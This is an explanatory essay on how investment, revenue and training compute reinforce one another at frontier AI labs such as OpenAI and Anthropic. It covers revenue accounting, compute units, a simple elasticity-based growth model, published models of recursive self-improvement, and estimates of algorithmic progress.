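# How investment, revenue and training compute reinforce one another in frontier AI

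## What is the feedback between capital and compute?

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude; Google, Meta and SpaceX each run a lab inside a larger business. All of them depend on compute, the computing power supplied by specialised AI chips in large data centres. A lab uses compute to develop a model and then to run it for customers. Payments from customers and much larger sums from investors pay for more compute, which the lab uses to develop its next model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, calls this the "compute feedback loop", in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI".

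The loop has four links if investors are counted as a separate step. The first link is from compute to better models. More compute lets a lab train a larger model on more data and run more experiments to find better methods.

Better models then earn revenue, mostly through subscriptions and usage fees. Answering customers also requires compute, so a lab with a popular model and too few chips cannot meet all its demand. New models do not always sell well, either. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites Wall Street Journal sources who largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's annualised revenue stalling at about $50 billion for two months in the autumn of 2026.

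Both revenue and expected revenue attract capital. Investors buy a claim on what a lab may earn later, so the money they supply can far exceed its sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports from the company's share prospectus of October 26, 2026 that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Its revenue from its first commercial sales in 2023 through that month adds up to about $21.3 billion.

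Finally, capital buys compute, though often with a long delay. Labs contract for capacity well before they need it. Some of Anthropic's contracted capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A lab therefore commits to buying compute based on a forecast of demand years ahead.

Better models can also help a lab get more use from the compute it already has, without new capital. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves the company's models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent. At that lower cost, the same spending supports 25 percent more usage.

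### Measuring compute and money

Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. R&D compute covers experiments, the generation of synthetic data, models that the lab never releases, and the final training run that produces the released model. That final run is usually a small part of R&D compute, so its cost is a poor guide to what a lab spends on development.

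Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. On this scale, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53. These figures compare peak speeds, and real workloads fall short of them by varying amounts.

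Labs more often talk in gigawatts, the electrical capacity of the data centres they use. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The unit is useful for planning electricity supply, but it doesn't reflect improvements in the chips. Including its share of the server, a GB200 draws 1,833 watts, compared with 1,275 for an H100, and performs two and a half times as many operations. A gigawatt of the newer chips therefore does about three quarters more computing than a gigawatt of the older ones.

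Both chips and training methods improve over time. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab triples its physical compute and its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, extrapolates recent sales to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is far higher than the revenue in the accounts. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, by You and Bye's figures, but booked $4.585 billion for the year because its sales in most months were much lower than in December.

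Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Who pays the upfront cost depends on the kind of lab.

### Labs that rent and labs whose parents own

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the compute they use from cloud partners, as Epoch AI notes. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents chiefly from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, also from SpaceX and others. Rent is an operating expense, so the capital expenditure appears in the accounts of whoever built the data centre. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, while its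 compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone.

Renting lets an AI company use data centres and chips that would take far more capital to build than it pays in a year. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would represent roughly $72 billion of other companies' capital, while its reported cloud spending for that year was $16.3 billion. The estimate is rough because many of the chips were older and cost different amounts. Renting also makes a company dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs for compute first. Around the end of September 2026, it began signing purchase commitments and leases for its own data centres, which partners will manage.

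Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get compute from their parent companies, which own most of it, so the loop between capital and compute includes the parents' other businesses. Google can pay for DeepMind's compute from advertising and cloud profits, so DeepMind doesn't have to rely on outside investors or revenue from its models. But it has to compete with other parts of Google for compute. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) divides the rest between DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements people see. Meta has a similar split, and since late 2025 it has also signed large contracts to rent compute from other cloud providers.

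SpaceX's AI arm fits neither description well. It began as xAI, Elon Musk's independent lab, which built the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It is now part of SpaceX and, like DeepMind, uses its parent's hardware. But SpaceX also rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor of its own lab.

### How the loop began

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when it put in $1 billion and became the lab's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had no significant product at the time.

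Six months later, in January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave a better reason for spending on compute. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When neither data nor model size limited training, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude. That autumn, Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar relationships for images, video and mathematics.

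Ten times the compute reduced loss by only 11 percent, but the result was valuable because the gains were regular enough for a lab to estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it. The papers did not cover whether anyone would pay for a lower loss, and for a while hardly anyone did. OpenAI's revenue for 2022, which included ChatGPT's first month, was reportedly $28 million.

ChatGPT provided the link to revenue that had been missing. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $1 billion during 2023, according to You and Bye, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold that year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure on AI across all companies was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, when Epoch AI put it at almost 1 percent of world output.

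### OpenAI's figures for the loop

The plainest statement of the loop by a lab is *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), written in January by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. She writes that investment in compute produces stronger models, stronger models bring wider adoption, and adoption brings the revenue which "funds the next wave of compute and innovation". She supports this with data over time on the capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses and on its annualised revenue. The table sets these figures beside Epoch AI's estimates of the same capacity in H100-equivalents, and the last two columns are calculated by division.

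| Year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Estimated H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | about $12,000 |

OpenAI's compute capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, and its revenue grew about tenfold. Sarah Friar, the company's CFO, concludes that its ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute in these years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue.

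The series rise together, but that does not show which drives which. Compute may have limited sales, so that each new data centre met demand that was already waiting. This is Friar's reading, and as a finance chief who has to raise money for data centres, she has an obvious interest in it. Sales, and investors' hopes of more sales, may instead have come first and paid for the capacity. Or better methods and a surge in public interest may have raised both. Three annual figures would look the same in all of these cases, and more than one may well be true. Friar herself allows that capacity sometimes leads usage and usage sometimes leads capacity.

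The close match between revenue and compute also depends on the unit. Revenue keeps pace with compute almost exactly when compute is measured in gigawatts. Measured in H100-equivalents, compute grew about seventeenfold while revenue grew tenfold, so revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 40 percent. The compute estimates are uncertain (Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents), but even the low end implies that compute grew faster than revenue. Chips also became cheaper for a given speed, so the decline did not necessarily hurt OpenAI's margins. But it suggests that any fixed ratio is between revenue and electrical power rather than between revenue and computing power.

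Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost fifteen times what it was a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure expenses were four times as high.

### Why the labs' revenue figures do not line up

Different labs' run rates are hard to compare, mainly because the companies differ in what they count as a sale. How they annualise matters less. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a formula that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews. The Decoder reports that OpenAI uses a similar method.

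Anthropic and OpenAI both sell partly through cloud providers, but they book the revenue differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross booking). OpenAI books only the share it receives (net booking). That share was 20 percent on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI would have booked $20 for the same sale there.

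Neither company is breaking a rule. The choice depends on which party is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the principal is the party that controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivery. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure. Anthropic still books revenue gross in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

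The size of this distortion depends on which company's figures one adjusts. A source who knows Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. That is plausible, since the cloud providers' cut reportedly came to $360 million in 2025, or 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue. On the run rates of late summer 2026, $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, the adjustment would narrow the gap from $25 billion to about $19–21 billion. Booking OpenAI's sales gross would make a bigger difference. A source told Semafor that it would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which The Decoder had put at around $25 billion in the spring. The two adjustments differ so much because Anthropic gives cloud providers a minority of each sale made through them, whereas OpenAI left four fifths of each Azure sale off its books. Since OpenAI and Microsoft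 renegotiated their contract in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those Azure sales, and they no longer appear in its revenue.

The difference also affects counts of compute. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on other companies' clouds, while OpenAI did not pay for the ones that ran its models on Azure. Epoch AI estimates that how these chips are counted can change a lab's total by 10 to 25 percent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. With a revenue run rate of $9 billion, that is about $6.4 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10.5 billion for OpenAI. Some of that gap may be real, but both revenue and gigawatts are counted differently for the two companies.

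## When does the loop sustain itself, and when does it level off?

How far the loop can grow a lab depends mainly on the elasticity of revenue, the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by one percent. Ten times the effective compute brings about 2.5 times the revenue at an elasticity of 0.4, and ten times the revenue at an elasticity of 1.

### A small model

Consider a lab that rents its compute and is funded only by its sales. Its revenue is proportional to its effective compute raised to the power e, the elasticity. Each year it spends a fixed share of the previous year's revenue on compute. Better chips let a dollar buy H times as much computing power as a year earlier, and better methods let each unit of computing power achieve A times as much.

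Suppose revenue grows by a factor G each year. Spending on compute then also grows by G, physical compute by G × H, and effective compute by G × H × A. Revenue follows effective compute with elasticity e, so growth is steady when

G = (G × H × A)ᵉ

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in G gives, for e below 1,

ln G = e / (1 − e) × ln(H × A)

The same formula applies to a lab that buys its chips, because when its purchases grow at a steady rate, its stock of chips grows at the same rate.

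Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so H is about 1.3. Published estimates of A range from about 3 to 10. The table uses values of 3 and 6 for A, with three guesses at e. Its figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Elasticity of revenue (e) | Yearly revenue growth if A = 3 | Yearly revenue growth if A = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
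| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 3.9 times | 7.8 times |

With e at 0.4 and A at 3, revenue and compute spending grow 2.5-fold a year, physical compute 3.2-fold and effective compute 9.7-fold. Raising e to 0.5 increases revenue growth to 3.9-fold a year, as much as doubling A would, and raising it to 0.6 increases revenue growth to 7.7-fold. Over three years, revenue grows about 15-fold if e is 0.4 and about 59-fold if it is 0.5. An error of 0.1 in this elasticity can therefore make a three-year revenue forecast wrong by a factor of about four. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls for more work on how revenue scales with compute.

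When e is below 1, the loop amplifies the growth that comes from technical progress but cannot sustain growth without it. If chips and methods stopped improving, H × A would equal 1, its logarithm would be zero, and revenue would level off. If progress continued but the lab kept its compute budget flat, revenue in the example would grow 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold with reinvestment.

Fast growth also slows towards the steady rate. Each year the gap between actual and steady growth, measured in logarithms, shrinks to a fraction e of its previous size. In the same example, a lab whose revenue has just grown tenfold would grow 4.3-fold the next year, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. Its growth rate would eventually level off, still far above that of an ordinary company.

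At an elasticity of 1, growth has no steady rate. Each year's growth factor is H × A times the previous one, so with A at 3, a lab that doubled its revenue this year would multiply it by 7.8 next year and by 30 the year after. The lab also no longer needs technical progress to keep growing, as long as each dollar of compute brings in enough revenue to pay for more than a dollar of compute the following year. Above 1, growth would speed up even with chips and methods frozen, provided the lab started above a certain size.

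Growth like that cannot last long. Chips would run short or customers would run out of uses worth paying for, and either would lower the elasticity. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that frontier compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. If revenue has a ceiling, the compute gap between frontier labs and developers with small budgets may shrink.

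### Investors, new customers and delays

Real labs also spend investors' money, which raises the ratio of compute spending to revenue. If that ratio grows by some factor every year, the factor is included with H and A inside the logarithm. Doubling the ratio every year would raise growth in the example from 2.5 to 3.9. But a lab that began by spending 50 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue would be spending $8 after four years, and at some point investors will refuse to fund a higher ratio. Once the ratio stops rising, growth gradually returns to 2.5.

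With e at 0.4, permanently doubling the ratio eventually makes effective compute 3.2 times as high as it would otherwise be, and revenue 1.6 times as high. If investors instead ask for profits and the lab halves the ratio each year, growth falls to a factor of about 1.6 a year for as long as the cuts last.

OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue seems to have risen only modestly recently. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about 2.5-fold between the end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

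Revenue can also grow without more effective compute, as more people and companies adopt existing models. If adoption alone adds 50 percent a year, growth in the example rises from 2.5 to 4.9, because the lab also reinvests the extra revenue. Growth from adoption ends once most potential customers have signed up. However, You and Bye suggest that each new level of capability may start its own adoption curve, as coding agents may have done in late 2025.

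This makes past growth a poor guide to e. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. For the formula alone to produce that growth, e would have to be about 0.53 if A is 3, or 0.43 if A is 6. Some of the growth surely came from adoption and from investors' money, so the true elasticity could be lower.

In the model, a lab takes one year to turn revenue into working compute. Epoch AI allows a quarter or two between the sale of a chip and its operation, but the buyer may have waited much longer for the factory to make the chip and for builders to finish the data centre. When e is below 1, a longer delay lowers the level of compute but leaves the steady growth rate unchanged, because revenue two years ago was growing as fast as it was last year. If revenue grows 2.5-fold a year, one more year of delay means buying compute out of revenue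 that is 2.5 times smaller. Every adjustment also takes longer, whether to a boom or a slowdown.

Ordering ahead shortens the wait but exposes a lab to errors in its forecast. If it orders for fourfold annual revenue growth and revenue grows only 2.5-fold a year, its orders are 1.6 times too large after one year and 2.6 times too large after two.

### One lab and the whole industry

A lab that doubles its effective compute while its rivals stand still sells more AI to its own customers and wins some of theirs. When all labs double together, customers switching between labs roughly cancels out, so one lab's elasticity can be much higher than the industry's. For example, doubling alone might raise a lab's revenue by 74 percent, an elasticity of 0.8, while doubling in step with everyone else might raise it by only 32 percent, an elasticity of 0.4. With an elasticity of 0.8 and A at 3, the formula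 gives growth of 231 times a year. That rate is absurd, so a firm's elasticity must describe a period of catching up and cannot last.

Anthropic has been in such a period. Its annualised revenue grew ninefold in 2025, about twice as fast as the combined revenue of the two labs. It reportedly grew another sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while the combined figure grew 3.5-fold by August. You and Bye prefer the combined figure because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking its rival, though they still find the industry's growth astonishing.

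The same limit applies to compute. Epoch AI supposes the top two labs hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and increase theirs fourfold a year while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models. Some new models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took demand from competitors. Many apps used several models at once, which makes it easy to shift work between them. Fradkin still interprets the overall pattern as a sign that models differ enough for their makers to keep some pricing power.

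Later data from the same marketplace suggest that the market is growing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) looks at what followed the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models gained substantial market share, but usage of the leading labs' closed models also rose, and demand for AI chips did not fall. The data measure tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and more tokens may not bring more revenue if the price per token falls.

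Falling prices are the other reason to expect a lower elasticity for the industry. If a new method lets one lab serve requests at a third of the cost, that lab can keep the saving or use it to undercut its rivals. Once every lab uses the method, competition may force them to pass the saving on to customers, and industry revenue then rises only if usage more than triples. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) notes that some technical improvements can reduce revenue even though they make the product better for users.

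A better method and a larger data centre may therefore affect sales differently, although the formula treats them alike. If physical compute keeps an elasticity of 0.4 but shared methods raise industry revenue with an elasticity of only 0.2, steady growth with A at 3 falls from 2.5 to 1.7. A lab deciding whether to buy more compute considers its own elasticity, which is higher than the industry's. Several labs can each decide sensibly on that basis and together build more than the industry's revenue will support.

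### Published models of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represent AI progress as a network in which each arrow from one quantity to another has an elasticity. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates on its own when the loops' combined strength exceeds 1. Output in their model can represent a single AI firm's revenue, in which case one loop runs from capability to revenue to training compute and back to capability. If we ignore data, this loop's strength is the e of the small model, and the threshold is again 1.

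Cunningham and colleagues' full model has a lower threshold, because a lab's revenue also pays for experiments that improve its methods, so A partly depends on the loop. They do not calibrate this version, but their figures allow a rough calibration. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds of research effort, the loops through revenue reach the threshold when e × (1 + 2/3) = 1, or e = 0.6.

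AI's direct help with research would lower the threshold further. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this help could sustain an acceleration on its own if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. A survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up implies about 9 percent. Taken at face value, that figure would lower the threshold for e to about a quarter, below every elasticity in the table. It is probably much too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up, and because faster human work speeds up only part of research. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that A is constant. If a lab cuts its compute spending, its methods may also improve more slowly.

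*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback from research and the feedback from higher output together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors are enough to make growth explosive within six years. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition is that every dollar the economy allocates to running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. A lab faces a stricter test, because it can reinvest only the part of that output's value that customers pay it.

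*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy and AI, closes the loop through economic output. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks and raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Research spending determines how fast chips and software improve, while rapid expansion drives up the cost of compute. Investment is set by an imaginary planner who can see decades ahead and maximises the present value of the whole world's consumption, rather than by a rule tying spending to AI revenue.

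With default settings, this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The five largest American spenders actually invested $381 billion, for all purposes. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute the planner's figure to the size of the potential gain, since the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. The figure barely changes if AI firms capture only a fraction of the benefits. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks still leaves investment at about 15 percent of world output.

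Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation, the cost of robots and mistakes in the model, but say they cannot tell which matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence seems weak, because the model's figure for first-year investment is off by a factor of about 65. The model does show that today's revenue matters little once investors look far enough ahead, and that much then depends on their beliefs about automation.

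The forecasting group AI Futures uses revenue differently in a 2026 version of its model, to judge how close AI is to fully automating coding. It assumes that the leading lab's revenue grows exponentially with its score on the capabilities index, and that the score rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Together, these assumptions give revenue a constant elasticity with respect to effective compute, as in the small model. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold increase in compute raises the index by about 15 points, so the elasticity would be about 1.

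That number probably overstates the effect of compute, since it credits capability with sales growth that had other causes. AI Futures mentions changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that goes to inference, and wider adoption is another cause. To allow for this, its forecasters assume that revenue is currently growing by a factor of five to seven a year, although Anthropic's grew tenfold a year for several years. Their model also takes compute growth as an input, so higher revenue in the model does not pay for more chips.

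Simpler projections extend the current trend. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's revenue and costs will both grow about threefold a year through 2027, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes threefold annual revenue growth as labs' current trend. In the small model, threefold growth requires an elasticity of about 0.45 if A is 3 and about 0.35 if A is 6. Neither value is implausible, and many combinations of A and elasticity fit the trend, so the trend is not enough to determine which is correct.

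### Spending that follows expectations

The order of events in the small model may be wrong. On a rival view, labs and cloud companies spend what they can raise, which depends on the profits investors expect many years from now. Present revenue then matters mostly as evidence about those future profits. Anthropic fits this view well, having raised more than six times its lifetime revenue by mid-2026.

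*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) formalizes this view. In the basic version of the model, a firm adds capital until the expected return on the last unit just covers the cost of funds and depreciation. The right amount of capital depends on how productive AI is now and on the chance of a sudden jump in productivity, but not on how much cash the firm has earned.

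Wachter and Wachter infer firms' expectations from their capital spending. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The firms' guidance and analysts' figures point to about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify such an increase, and that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match.

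This reading of the figures is coherent, but it cannot show that revenue is unimportant. Wachter and Wachter assume that financing adjusts without friction and that the last dollar invested breaks even on average, so their model cannot be used to identify a lab that investors refuse to fund or a boom in which investors are wrong. The five firms they study also have large profits from other businesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

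Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two views. They agree that labs fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations, and propose measuring how much a gain in capability adds to a lab's whole budget, through sales or fundraising. This budget elasticity can replace the revenue elasticity in the formula. It could well be higher, since one impressive model can bring in more from investors in a month than from customers in a year.

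It is also likely to be less stable. *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from current trends, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling if investments fail to generate revenue. Investors could lose confidence even while sales are growing fast. If they fund a lab in proportion to the revenue they expect in two years' time, and lower their forecast of yearly growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold, expected revenue falls from 16 times the present figure to about 6 times, and the lab's budget shrinks by about 60 percent.

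## Does more compute bring better models and more revenue?

The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute depends on how much a model improves with more compute and how much more the better model earns than the last one. A lab can train a better model without earning more from it, and some sales growth has little to do with compute or model quality.

### What ten times the compute buys

The scaling laws that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues published in 2020 already implied diminishing returns, since each further 11 percent cut in the loss requires ten times as much compute. But customers pay for what a model can do rather than for a low loss.

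Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Individual benchmarks are poor for this purpose, because old models fail every question on the hard ones and new models answer nearly everything on the easy ones. The study therefore used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks and fitted three kinds of number to them: a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score is

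score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Many models took several of the same tests, so the fit can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if no single test suits both. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues then related capability to F, the number of operations in a model's training:

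C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods. k can be estimated separately from b by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Across three generations of Meta's open Llama models, these comparisons gave an average k of 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, whether the budget rises from $10 million to $100 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. With 2023 methods, matching GPT-5's capability would have taken roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute.

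Some large training runs did disappoint. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest known pretraining runs at the time, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.32 above GPT-4o, a gain the formula would predict from about seven times the compute. The much smaller o1-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering.

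Diminishing returns in capability don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in revenue. Suppose each extra unit of capability multiplied a lab's revenue by ten. Ten times the compute would then multiply revenue by about 2.4 (an elasticity of 0.39), however large the lab already was. Benchmarks can't establish whether customers value each further unit that much.

### How much of the progress comes from methods?

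In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Better methods contributed about 0.30 of that, slightly more than half, which is equivalent to the compute needed to reach a given capability falling about sixfold a year. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training runs growing about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's trend of four- to fivefold growth. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because Epoch AI's researchers produced both sets of figures.

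The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, mainly because k is hard to estimate. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold improvement a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies twentyfold. Methods added somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units of capability a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the total. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

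Estimates from other data are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This measures how little compute a follower needs to match an existing model, which is easier than advancing the frontier. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of this progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

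Outsiders also have to guess how much compute the leading labs use. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic released in December 2026, reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, studies that rely on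 outsiders' estimates attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods.

A frontier lab can perform 10²⁶ operations with a small share of its total capacity. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At a third of their peak speed, a million could perform that many operations in less than two days, or in about three and a half days using slower 16-bit arithmetic. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total even includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He had previously guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

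Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, so it has an interest in looking efficient. But it also proposes that regulators lower their compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of its own models under the rules, so the figure is not purely self-serving.

Kaplan's comparison of loss and capability helps explain how models improved without much larger training runs. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, despite a worse pretraining loss. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The evaluations used different settings, so the exact gaps matter less than their direction.

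OpenAI's loss data show a similar pattern until late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Measures of capability have not sped up to match. One possible reason for the mismatch is that OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text. Even if the acceleration is real, the loss curve can't show whether larger data centres or better methods caused it.

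### Finding better methods takes compute too

Labs still need to buy chips even if their researchers are good at finding better methods, because researchers find those methods by running experiments, and some methods help only in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the training compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50, and that some other scale-dependent improvements help little or even do harm in small tests. A lab with few chips might test such a method and wrongly discard it.

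DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. US export controls limited the Chinese lab's access to the best chips, yet its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million chip-hours, which a million such chips would finish in under three hours. But this figure leaves out the experiments that led to the training recipe, and a final run needs less compute partly because of that earlier work.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. In its forecasts, a slowdown in compute therefore holds back AI progress both by making training runs smaller and by slowing research.

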